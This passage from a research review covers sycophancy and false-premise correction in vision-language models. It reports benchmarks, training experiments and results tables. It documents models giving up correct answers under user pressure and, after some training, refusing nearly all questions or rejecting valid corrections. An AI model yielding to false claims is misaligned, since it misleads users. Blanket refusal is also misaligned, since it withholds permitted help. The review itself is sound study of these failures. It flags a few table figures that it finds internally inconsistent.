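Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, asked five models 2,003 questions about 751 images. They asked each question without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one. The last column below is the share of all questions on which a wrong hint changed a right answer to a wrong one, divided by the model's accuracy without a hint.

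| Model | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint | Right answers lost to a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 81% | 73% | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% | about 11% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% | about 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 61% | 46% | about 25% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48% | 69% | 28% | about 48% |

GPT-5's accuracy with a wrong hint is the same as its accuracy without a hint in all six image categories. This match may be a copying error, so the wrong-hint figures are somewhat uncertain.

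The effect of a hint depends heavily on the picture. On puzzle images, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct one and 3% with a wrong one, so it nearly always followed the hint. On images chosen for their text, the same model scored 79%, 82% and 77%. It seems to rely on the user mainly when it can't work out the answer itself, which is reasonable up to a point. A model can therefore become more resistant to false claims by getting better at interpreting images, without any change in how it treats the user.

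### Denial after a correct answer

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, compared attached opinions with denials directly. Their questions concern clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. For each of five recent reasoning models, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly without pressure. They then asserted a wrong answer, either within the question or in a second turn after the model had answered. These are the shares of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer:

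| Model | Wrong answer within the question | Wrong answer in a second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Grok 4.2 became much more resistant to false claims when it had already given an answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less resistant. A model's resistance to an opinion attached to the question is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a user denying its answer, even when the questions and the false claims are the same.

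The phrasing also mattered. When the wrong answer was part of the question, stating it plainly succeeded in 58% of cases on average, while stressing the user's confidence in it succeeded in only 24%. When Islam and colleagues tried other wordings, plain statements remained the most effective, but the ranking of the weaker forms of pressure was less reliable.

They also tested whether a model that had given in would recover if they replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with its own earlier, correct reasoning. They left the user's claim in place and asked only for the final answer. On the mathematical questions, 79% of the wrong answers became right. This is not very surprising, since the restored reasoning leads to the right answer. On the pathology questions, only 31% did, so the models mostly still agreed with the user even with a correct analysis of the image in their context.

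The user's claim is wrong in all these tests, so a model that ignored users altogether would get a perfect score. Tests of trained models therefore also need cases where the user is right.

### The same false description for seven turns

In FPCO-Dialog, the user never argues but keeps using the same false description, whatever the model replies. Ma and colleagues built one conversation for each of 1,080 photographs, about a person, vehicle, animal or food item in it. They did not train any of the 20 models they tested, so the results are a baseline for later training studies.

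The average correction rates given earlier, 56% for identity, 41% for attributes and 15% for location, cover models that differ widely. Qwen-VL-Max corrected 69% of all false descriptions, GPT-4o 48%, GPT-5.4 29% and GPT-5 only 8%. Yet GPT-5 lost the fewest right answers to wrong hints in PENDULUM. A model can evidently overlook or tolerate a false description and still resist pressure to change its answer.

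Tolerating the false description is often harmless. In one example, the user asks about the crust of "the large cheese pizza on a black tray near an oven". The oven detail is false, but the user plainly means the pizza in the picture, and the model correctly answers that its crust is golden-brown, so a correction would add little. The correction rate doesn't show whether the answer to the main question is right. A model can also correct the user and still answer, as Qwen3.6-Plus did when it pointed out that the "cat" was a dog and then answered the question about its mouth.

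The explanation that models let false claims pass because they are harmless is less convincing for false attributes in crowded pictures. The models corrected about 50% of false attributes when the photograph had a single clear target, 39% when it had several separate targets and 34% when the targets overlapped. A wrong colour could point to the wrong object when there are several possible targets, so the models made fewer corrections in the pictures where a correction would be more useful.

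Ma and colleagues checked whether the differences between types depended on wording by rewriting the false descriptions for 30 images in two further ways and testing three models on the first false question. The models corrected 75% of false identities, 73% of false attributes and 59% of false locations. The gap for location was much smaller than in the main test, and the full order of the three types held in only 73% of random selections from the new wordings.

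For ten of the 20 models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between the first false question and the last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest fall, from 30% to 14%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 65%. A model may make fewer corrections without having come to accept the false description, just as a person might stop after correcting someone several times.

Another complication is that the three accurate questions at the start of each conversation give the model the right description in words, so it could notice the change from "train" to "bus" without looking at the image again. A high correction rate is therefore only partial evidence that a model checks the user's words against the picture.

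### MM-SY: training a model to hold its answer

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) studied denial in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* with a benchmark called MM-SY. It has 150 multiple-choice questions for each of ten tasks, including counting, colour, object presence and position, but not reading text. After the model answers correctly, the user asks it to choose a particular wrong option. The request can be suggestive, polite or harsh.

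Before any special training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave in 95% of the time. GPT-4V gave in to 31% of the suggestive requests and 57% of the harsh ones. On average, the eight openly available models gave in most often on object presence (71%) and least often on recognising objects (58%), with position in between (65%), so the particular weakness on location in FPCO-Dialog doesn't appear here.

Li, Ji and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B more resistant in three ways. The simplest was to instruct it to be confident and stand up for what is right. For SFT, they repeated LLaVA's usual instruction training but included 1,000 conversations with pushback among its 665,000 examples, a method adapted from work on text-only models. For DPO, they used 10,000 such conversations, with the loss given earlier.

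Both kinds of training were meant to teach the model when to change its answer. The target or preferred response keeps the first answer if it is right and the user's suggestion is wrong, and accepts the suggestion if the reverse is true. The two cases have equal weight in the loss.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | First answers correct | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
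| Before training | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| With the instruction | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| After SFT | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% |
| After DPO | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

The original model accepted nearly every suggestion, so its 98.6% acceptance rate for correct ones doesn't show that it could recognise them. After SFT, its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher for correct suggestions than for wrong ones. It could therefore tell them apart to a modest degree, but it had also become much less open to correction. After DPO, the model rejected almost every suggestion, whether right or wrong.

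The DPO result is odd because half of the loss was supposed to reward accepting valid corrections. In the response templates printed in the paper's appendix, every preferred response keeps the original answer and every rejected one accepts the user's. These are only excerpts, but if the full set is similar, the model could have learned to reject users' corrections regardless of what the image shows.

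However, a model that refuses valid corrections may still be using the image. Its first answer was wrong, often because it misread the image, and it will refuse the correction if it looks again and makes the same mistake.

Wrong suggestions succeeded less often on every task. The table shows only the tasks closest to the claim types, and the other four improved about as much.

| Task | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
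|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 98.9% | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| Object recognition | 96.7% | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| Counting | 98.2% | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| Colour | 98.2% | 19.8% | 12.0% |
| Other attributes | 98.4% | 15.8% | 4.2% |
| Position | 98.4% | 20.9% | 6.9% |

The detailed SFT results average about 18% over the ten tasks, compared with 25.4% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but either figure is a large improvement.

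These even gains may not show transfer, because the training questions are a random sample from the same collection as the test questions. The training examples differ from the test examples but probably cover all ten tasks, and Li, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unseen tasks. They also do not say whether any of the user's wordings in the test were absent from training.

The tests of the trained models also stop after one round of pushback, as the training conversations do. When the researchers tried up to five rounds on three untrained models, the rate of giving in rose by less than 5%. Those models mostly gave in during the first round, but a trained model that holds out in the first round could still give in later.

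Finally, Li, Ji and colleagues examined how the training affected attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the model's processing. Both SFT and DPO increased attention to the image relative to the text in the upper half of the model. When the researchers directly increased attention to the image in the original model, without training, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 94.6% to 64.4%, but acceptance of correct ones fell almost as much, from 98.6% to 67.0%. The change made the model less responsive to the user without making it better at recognising when the user was right.

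### Reflective tuning

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, tried to avoid this stubbornness by having the model reason about the user's opinion before answering. They tested it on eleven subtasks of MME, the yes/no benchmark used for LRV-Instruction. Each question appears without an opinion and in six other versions:

| Form | The user is right | The user is wrong |
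|---|---|---|
| Opinion with the question | Supports the correct answer | Supports the wrong answer |
| Opinion with the question | Doubts the wrong answer | Doubts the correct answer |
| Denial in a second round | Denies a wrong first answer | Denies a correct first answer |

The opinions are mild and end with "but I'm really not sure". For the denials, Pi and colleagues write the first answer into the conversation. The user then replies that it doesn't seem right and asks the model to answer again.

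They report three rates. The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the model's answer without an opinion, so it counts helpful changes as well as harmful ones. The other two separate these:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{right answers that become wrong when the user is wrong}}{\text{answers that are right without an opinion}}$$

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that become right when the user is right}}{\text{answers that are wrong without an opinion}}$$

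LLaVA-1.5-7B gave in 95% of the time on MM-SY but had a sycophancy rate of only 19% here. The questions and the form of pushback differ, and the gentle wording probably helped. Small changes in wording had large effects. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1,704 out of 2,200 with wording that doubted the correct answer and 1,261 with wording that supported the wrong one, although the two are equivalent on a yes/no question.

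Pi and colleagues think that models give in partly because they lack confidence in what they see. When they replaced the image with a written description, the models changed their answers less often. In the most extreme case, the flip rate of InternVL2-Llama3-76B fell from 13.1% to 0.1%. However, the description contained the information needed to answer, which made the task much easier. Lowering the image resolution is a fairer test, but it raised the flip rate by less than four percentage points in every model.

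The training method, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning, teaches the model to describe the relevant parts of the image, consider whether the user's opinion fits them, and then answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the opinions and the reasoning for about 30,000 training examples. Pi and colleagues compared this method with plain fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give the answer without the first two steps.

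The table below gives the average score for the three versions in which the user is wrong and for the three in which the user is right. The maximum score is 2,200.

| Model and training | Score, no opinion | Score, user wrong | Score, user right | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 1,847 | 1,541 | 1,844 | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, plain | 1,754 | 1,752 | 1,774 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
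| Qwen2-VL-7B, reflective | 1,827 | 1,856 | 1,858 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 1,442 | 1,037 | 1,576 | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain | 1,320 | 1,322 | 1,326 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, reflective | 1,406 | 1,403 | 1,425 | 6.6% | 25.2% |

Plain fine-tuning almost eliminated sycophancy, but it also eliminated most corrections. The tuned model seems to have ignored the conversation and answered the question afresh, rather than learning to stick to its original answer, as Pi and colleagues suggest. When they wrote a wrong first answer into the conversation, plain-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B still scored 1,794, whereas a model that stuck to that answer would have scored close to zero.

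Reflective tuning looks much better on the two rates because it kept most of the corrections, but the scores suggest a less favourable reading. The tuned Qwen2-VL-7B scored almost the same whether the user was right or wrong, and slightly higher in both cases than when the user gave no opinion. If it had learned to recognise and use valid corrections, it should have done clearly better when the user was right. Many of the corrected answers may have changed only because the model reasoned again in response to a different prompt. Checking this would require knowing how often its wrong answers became right when the user was also wrong.

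The comparison with plain fine-tuning may also be unfair, because Pi and colleagues describe the plain training data as containing misleading opinions, whereas the reflective data also include valid corrections. In a further experiment that partly addresses this, they trained Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the image and answer without the reflection step in between. Its correction rate was 10.2% and its sycophancy rate 1.6%. If this training used the same mixture of opinions, the reflection step accounts for most of the difference in corrections.

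Prompting the original model to follow the three steps, without training it to do so, raised its sycophancy rate from 13.0% to 35.1%. Long reasoning alone therefore does not protect against sycophancy, as the results of Islam and colleagues also suggest. The reasoning also increased the time needed to answer 1,200 questions from 2 minutes 9 seconds to 7 minutes 39 seconds.

The reflective training data include opinions both within the question and in a second round, so testing either form does not measure transfer. Neither training nor testing includes longer conversations. The test wordings are probably new to the model, because GPT-4o-mini was asked to write arguments based on the image, not brief expressions of doubt. The text translation and code reasoning subtasks have no obvious counterpart in the training data, but Pi and colleagues do not report separate scores for them.

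### From single questions to pushback

Neither the MM-SY experiments nor those of Pi and colleagues test a trained model on questions that presuppose something false. The tests of LRV-Instruction, SESAME, Antidote, FINER and JBA described earlier end with the model's first answer, so they don't measure how it responds to pushback. These experiments therefore leave open whether learning to resist false premises helps a model withstand pushback, or whether learning to withstand pushback helps it resist false premises.

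There are reasons to doubt that training on pushback would help with false premises in single questions, or the reverse. In training on pushback, the false claim is usually separate from the question, so a model can succeed by ignoring the user's opinion and answering the question alone. That strategy fails when a user asks what colour the cat is in an image with no cat, because the false claim is part of the question. A model trained on single questions gets no practice responding to a user who rejects its correction.

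LLaVA-1.5-7B would be convenient for testing transfer in both directions, because training with Antidote made it reject most false premises about absent objects, while the original model gives in to nearly every denial on MM-SY. Researchers could ask the Antidote-trained version about an absent bridge and, after it corrects the premise, insist that the bridge is there. They would also need cases where the model wrongly denies a visible bridge and the user is right to insist. For the reverse test, they could give the versions trained on MM-SY's conversations Antidote's false-premise questions and the matching true-premise questions.

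## Tuned models on other test suites

The FINER experiment that trained each copy of a model on one type of question used almost only FINER's own tests. Xiao and colleagues also trained four models on the full mixture and scored them on eight test suites by other researchers. The mixture covers objects, attributes and relations, so these scores can't isolate transfer between claim types, but they do show how much of the improvement remains on questions from other sources.

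The eight suites are:

- POPE: yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture
- RePOPE: POPE with corrected labels
- DASH: yes/no questions about single objects, with difficult pictures from the web
- AMBER: yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations
- CRPE relations: questions about the subject, the object or the predicate of one relation, where the predicate is the relation itself, such as "riding"
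- HallusionBench: yes/no questions about visual illusions and misleading prior knowledge
- MMHal-Bench: a small set of open questions of eight types, graded by a language model
- HaloQuest, by Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024): open questions that have a false premise, lack necessary information or depend on a difficult visual detail

The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points. The two FINER rows use paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap. A fall in the MMHal-Bench row is an improvement.

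| Suite | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-3.5-8B | InternVL-3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINER, objects | +23.1 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +5.5 |
| FINER, relations | +16.6 | +8.2 | +14.3 | +24.2 |
| POPE | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| RePOPE | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| DASH | −0.6 | +2.0 | +6.2 | +5.5 |
| AMBER | +6.9 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| CRPE relations | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| HallusionBench | +3.3 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
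| HaloQuest | +19.3 | +6.0 | +11.1 | +6.0 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | −3.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Thirty of the 32 changes on the other suites are improvements, but ten of those are smaller than one point. The large gains are mostly on HaloQuest.

### Small gains on relations

The contrast is largest for relations. InternVL-3.5-14B gained 24.2 points on FINER's relation questions and 1.8 on CRPE's. The 8B model gained 14.3 points on FINER's and 0.3 on CRPE's.

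The scoring explains some of this. Suppose a model already answers every true-premise question correctly and improves by 24 points on the false-premise ones. Its paired accuracy rises by 24 points, but its ordinary accuracy over both halves rises by only 12. That would still be far more than the gain on CRPE.

Another possible explanation is that the models had little room to improve. One way to check this is to calculate the share of errors that training removed:

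$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}$$

| Suite | InternVL-3.5-8B | Errors removed | InternVL-3.5-14B | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINER, relations | 49.8 → 64.1 | 28% | 47.0 → 71.2 | 46% |
| RePOPE | 91.5 → 93.1 | 19% | 91.8 → 93.6 | 22% |
| DASH | 68.3 → 74.5 | 20% | 55.8 → 61.3 | 12% |
| CRPE relations | 67.7 → 68.0 | 1% | 67.2 → 69.0 | 5% |
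| HaloQuest | 62.4 → 73.5 | 30% | 65.0 → 71.0 | 17% |

Limited room for improvement is a good explanation for the small gains on absent objects. The 8B model gained only 1.6 points on RePOPE and 6.2 on DASH, but its errors fell by about a fifth on each. Older models with much lower scores could gain more. When Wang, Bingham and colleagues trained mPLUG-Owl on HaloQuest and ordinary image questions, its accuracy on POPE's random absent objects rose from 50% to 64%.

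It doesn't explain the results on CRPE, where both InternVL models still answered about a third of the questions incorrectly. The length of FINER's descriptions doesn't explain them either. CRPE covers one relation at a time, but the models also improved on FINER questions with only one relation, by 21.1 points for the 14B model and 13.0 for the 8B model.

The form of the question may matter more. A CRPE question does not have to contain a false claim, so a tendency to reject claims helps little. The model has to identify which relation holds. If FINER training had made the models much better at identifying relations, they should have improved on CRPE too, especially on its predicate questions. On those, the 14B model gained 2.4 points and the 8B model 0.1.

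AMBER's questions are closer to FINER's because they ask directly whether a claim is true. In the supplement, Xiao and colleagues report AMBER scores by category:

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 82.0 → 83.5 | 93.6 → 92.6 | 58.7 → 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1 → 84.0 | 95.7 → 96.2 | 75.6 → 77.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 88.0 → 88.2 | 80.1 → 80.6 |
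| InternVL-3.5-14B | 82.6 → 82.5 | 89.4 → 91.0 | 81.9 → 81.5 |

LLaVA-1.6 gained 20 points on AMBER's relation questions, which accounts for almost all of its overall gain on the suite. But this only brought it to about where the newer models were before training, and those models barely improved. Training may have fixed a basic weakness that the newer models no longer had.

The two InternVL rows are less reliable than the others. The 8B model's overall AMBER score before training is 88.2, which is higher than all three of its category scores, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

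The relation results suggest that what the newer models learned was fairly narrow. The models got much better at FINER's relation questions, even short ones, but not much better at judging relations in other tests.

### HaloQuest by type of question

HaloQuest is the most useful of the eight suites for premise correction because half of its test questions have a false premise and the model answers freely. Wang, Bingham and colleagues divide the 608 test questions into three types:

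- 304 false-premise questions
- 121 questions with insufficient context, which the picture alone can't answer
- 183 visually challenging questions, which have an answer but require careful counting, spatial judgement or attention to detail

| Model | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.9 → 73.9 | 38.0 → 57.0 | 50.5 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.2 → 87.5 | 76.0 → 86.7 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
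| InternVL-3.5-8B | 64.4 → 80.7 | 51.2 → 66.9 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 70.0 → 79.2 | 54.5 → 61.2 | 63.7 → 63.7 |

All the improvement came from questions where the model should object or say it can't tell. Scores on the visually challenging questions changed by at most about one question. This is mildly reassuring about over-correction, because a model that had begun to reject everything would have done worse on those questions. They aren't matched controls, though, and a model could start declining questions it would have answered wrongly anyway without changing its score.

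The gains on HaloQuest's false-premise questions do not show transfer to a new claim type, because those questions are mostly about absent objects, and FINER's training data contain many of those. However, the training data mention absent objects in direct questions such as "Can you see a pillar?", while their "what" questions mostly presuppose a false attribute. HaloQuest asks about an absent object as if it were there. The models therefore seem to have handled a new combination of claim type and question form, in open answers and on different images.

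The gains on insufficient-context questions are more surprising. A question about something outside the picture may have no false premise, and FINER's training questions all have an answer or a correction that the picture supports. The models apparently became more willing to withhold an answer in general. Without HaloQuest scores for the copies trained on a single type of question, we can't tell which part of the training caused this.

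These scores also depend on the grader. HaloQuest's judge, Gemini-1.5-Pro, was no longer available, so Xiao and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash instead. The same judge graded the original and trained models, so their scores can be compared with each other, but not with older published results.

### Training on errors in the model's own answers

Methods other than FINER training can also improve results on HaloQuest. *RLAIF-V* (2024) describes a method that ranks a model's answers using feedback from openly available models. Unlike FINER, which targets errors in the user's question, this method targets errors in the model's own answers.

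Xiao and colleagues compared RLAIF-V-12B with OmniLMM-12B, the model it started from. The HaloQuest score rose from 39.9 to 62.4, a larger gain than for any of the four FINER-trained models. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 34% to 29%. But accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.3% on DASH, by 1.2 points on HallusionBench, and by less than half a point on POPE and RePOPE. On AMBER, RLAIF-V-12B gained 5.0 points on relations and lost 4.0 on attributes.

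A model can therefore make a large gain on HaloQuest without training on false premises, and may still not get better at answering direct questions about absent objects. There are no scores by question type for RLAIF-V, so part of its gain could have come from the visually challenging questions.

Other methods produce similarly uneven results. In the supplement, Xiao and colleagues compare several that start from the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which makes the comparison much fairer. HALVA trains a model on pairs of correct and hallucinated answers. REVERSE trains a model to mark uncertain phrases as it writes and then revise them.

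| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | AMBER | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 22.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 85.2 | 76.8 | 32.3 | not reported |
| HALVA | 84.8 | 83.4 | 54.0 | 23.9 |
| REVERSE | 85.9 | 74.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| FINER | 86.7 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 38.8 |

HALVA gained 8.7 points on AMBER's yes/no questions but almost nothing on HaloQuest's open questions, and REVERSE did the opposite. FINER raised both scores, although it reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench far less than RLAIF-V or REVERSE did.

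FINER training also slightly reduced errors that the models make unprompted. When the two InternVL models and Qwen2.5-VL described AMBER's pictures, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. InternVL-3.5-14B still hallucinated in 54.4% of its descriptions.

### Low FINER scores without a starting point

Xiao and colleagues also gave the FINER questions to models that other researchers had trained to hallucinate less. RLHF-V, like LLaVA-RLHF, learned from human feedback. These are their paired accuracies on FINER-CompreCap, where random guessing gives 4%:

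| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 11.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| RLHF-V-13B | 13.4 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| RLAIF-V-12B | 62.2 | 39.6 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

They conclude that reducing hallucination on earlier datasets does "not directly translate" to FINER. As with LRV-V2, the scores can't establish this without the scores of these three models before tuning.

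Most frustratingly, Xiao and colleagues do not report FINER scores for OmniLMM-12B, though they tested it on the other eight suites. RLAIF-V's 62.2% on objects could therefore be a large gain over OmniLMM-12B, no gain or a loss.

On relations, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V did worse than random guessing, so they probably accepted nearly every description or rejected nearly every one.

### General ability and reading text

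A model that learns to object too often might become less useful in ordinary tasks. Xiao and colleagues checked for this with six benchmarks, including MMStar for general ability, ChartQA for charts and TextVQA for reading text in images. The average score rose for all four FINER-trained models, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. RLAIF-V's average fell by 0.6 points, mainly because of a 7.5-point loss on NaturalBench, which gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related questions correctly.

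These results make serious damage unlikely, but they are a weak test of over-correction. For example, MMStar's questions are multiple-choice, so a model can't easily reject the premise even if it would in conversation.

Training hardly changed the models' TextVQA scores, so it preserved their ability to read text in images. LLaVA-1.6 went from 63.7% to 63.9%, Qwen2.5-VL from 84.9% to 85.1% and InternVL-3.5-8B from 77.8% to 77.9%, while the 14B model stayed at 77.2%.

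TextVQA tests whether a model can read text in an image, not whether it rejects a false claim about that text. A model may correctly read the title of a book about technology projects when asked what the cover says, then invent a recipe when the user calls it a cookbook. TextVQA would still be useful alongside a test with misquoted signs or covers, because it could help separate failures to read from failures to correct the user.

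### Wrong labels and shared images

Errors in a test's labels can make an improvement look like a loss. On POPE's random absent objects and the matching questions about present ones, InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.7% after FINER training. With RePOPE's corrected labels, it rose from 95.4% to 95.9%. The 14B model also lost 0.4 points on POPE but gained 1.1 on RePOPE. This could happen if POPE lists some absent objects as present, because a model that learns to say they are absent would lose points for correct answers.

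Correcting the labels does not always make training look better. Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.8 points on POPE but only 0.4 on RePOPE, the version with corrected labels. With changes this small, label errors can account for much of the difference between two methods.

Several of these suites also share an image source, so improving on them is weak evidence of improvement on other kinds of pictures. FINER-CompreCap uses photographs from COCO, a popular image collection, and Xiao and colleagues note that POPE and AMBER depend on it too. They excluded COCO from their own training data, so the models did not simply memorise test images during this training. But the original models may have seen many COCO images in earlier training, which could have raised their starting scores and left less room for improvement.

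DASH takes its pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and HaloQuest combines photographs from Open Images with pictures from image generators. The InternVL models' gains of 5.5 to 11.1 points on these suites are therefore stronger evidence of improvement on new images than their gains on POPE.

### Unanswerable questions

Zhu, Duan and colleagues, in *MoHoBench*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, studied four types of question that a model should decline to answer:

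- questions that need outside context, such as why elephants are gathering near water
- questions with false premises, such as how the elephants keep warm in a blizzard that isn't there
- subjective or philosophical questions
- vague questions, such as the colour of "the thing behind them"

It would be very informative to train models on only some of these types and then test them on each type separately. Zhu and colleagues instead trained on data from the same benchmark, apparently covering all four types, and reported only the overall refusal rate. According to the longer version, *MoHoBench* (2025), the training data combined 5,000 pairs that favour refusal with 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V's training data. The test has 330 questions of each type.

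SFT raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 28.9% to 98.9%. The missing scores by type hardly matter here, because the model answered only about 15 of the 1,320 questions. Even if all 15 had false premises, it still refused 95% of that type. DPO raised the rate to 83.0%, which leaves much more uncertainty. If all the questions the model answered were of one type, it refused only 32% of that type.

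Most of the gain probably has little to do with false premises, which left the least room for improvement. In a separate test, five untrained models, including this one, refused on average 67% of questions with false premises, 30% of those with missing context, 12% of vague questions and 4% of subjective ones.

Refusing is also easier than correcting, and the grader accepts both "the image does not depict a blizzard" and a bare refusal. A second score, from 1 to 10, rates how well the model explains its refusals, with 1 to 3 for those with no explanation. Qwen2.5-VL's average was 7.0 before tuning, 3.1 after SFT and 6.2 after DPO, so many of the new refusals after SFT probably had very little explanation.

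The test includes no answerable questions, so it can't detect over-correction. MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, provides an indirect check. In one experiment, the researchers trained only on COCO images and tested on 1,058 questions about images from HaloQuest. Qwen2.5-VL refused 99.9% of the questions after DPO, but its MMMU score fell from 50.9% to 17.0%. After training with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, it refused 98.5% and scored 51.2% on MMMU.

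## Learned refusal or checking the image: explanations compared

A model that refuses 99.9% of questions has clearly not learned to check pictures. Most trained models are harder to judge, because four main types of change could each raise the same scores.

Under general checking, the model learns to check whatever the user takes for granted against the image. If the response is type-bound, the model might learn to notice missing objects, however the user asks about them, but treat false counts as it did before training. A template-bound response depends on the form of the question, so the model might reject any false claim in "Can you see …?" but accept the same claim in "Where is …?". With a blanket "no", the model objects more often, whatever the image shows.

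| Account | Held-out type, trained question form | Trained type, new question form | True-premise controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General checking | Gain | Gain | Little change |
| Type-bound response | No gain | Gain | Little change |
| Template-bound response | Gain | No gain | Little change |
| Blanket "no" | More false premises rejected | More false premises rejected | More true premises rejected |

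Testing an untrained claim type in the trained question form can't show whether a model has learned to check images generally or only to respond to that form. Telling these apart requires an untrained type in a new question form, with true-premise controls. FINER contains four such cases. Models trained on objects and models trained on relations were tested on "what" questions about false attributes, and models trained on "what" questions were tested on objects and on relations. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.2 points, which is consistent with some general checking, but not much.

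The other FINER results don't fit a single account either. Object training helped with relations, but the transfer ratio was only 0.26. A purely type-bound response would not have helped at all. Attribute training hardly helped when a "what" question assumed the false attribute, which looks template-bound. It also lowered the object score, which none of the four accounts predicts. Training can also produce a response narrower than a type-bound one. In the TIDE experiments, a model that had learned to decline to answer when the image was blank still gave unsupported answers for 92% of wrong images.

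### Seeing the fact and using it

Correcting a false premise takes two steps. The model has to perceive the relevant fact, and then use it against the user's claim. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which it perceives the fact, and $u$ the share of those in which it goes on to correct the user. Then

$$\text{correction rate} = p \times u$$

To use invented numbers, suppose a model perceives 95% of the facts about which objects are present but only 60% of the counts, and training improves the second step equally for both.

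| Claim type (invented example) | Perceives the fact | Uses it | Corrects the premise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 95% | 50% → 90% | 47.5% → 85.5% | 38 points |
| Count | 60% | 50% → 90% | 30% → 54% | 24 points |

The model's tendency to use what it sees improved by exactly the same amount for both types, although the last column alone might suggest that it had mostly learned about absent objects. Unequal gains therefore do not prove narrow learning. To measure the second step, a tester should also ask a neutral question, such as how many girls are in the picture, and score corrections only where the model answers that question correctly.

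The transfer ratio does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the model in the example trained only on absent objects, while a comparison model trained directly on false counts. If direct training also brings the second step to 90% but does not change perception, the comparison model gains 24 points on counts and the ratio is correctly 1. But if direct training also improves counting, so that the comparison model perceives 75% of the counts, it gains 37.5 points and the ratio drops to 0.64, even though the second step carried over completely.

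But better perception probably doesn't explain FINER's low ratio on relations, because the same base model got barely better at identifying relations on CRPE after training on the full mixture.

The formula is a simplification, since a model can reject a false count without counting correctly and can guess the answer to the neutral question. If training changes which neutral questions the model answers correctly, the rates before and after training cover different pictures, so using only the pictures for which it answers the neutral question correctly both times is safer.

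### Right on the neutral question, wrong on the misleading one

*Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMVU, a benchmark built around this distinction, with 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions in 12 categories. One question in each pair asks directly about something visible, and the other is designed to mislead the model about it. Some of the misleading questions contain a false assumption, while others add a hypothetical change or irrelevant details, so the benchmark covers more than premise correction.

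The misleading rate is the share of pairs with a correct neutral answer in which the model gets the misleading question wrong. In the notation above, it is $1-u$. The benchmark's other score is paired accuracy, so the published figures also reveal $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{paired accuracy}}{1-\text{misleading rate}}$$

For GPT-4o, this gives 89% on the presence of objects and 62% on numbers, close to the invented example. But GPT-4o also did worse on numbers at the second step, failing the misleading question in 38% of the number pairs it had understood, compared with 16% of the presence pairs.

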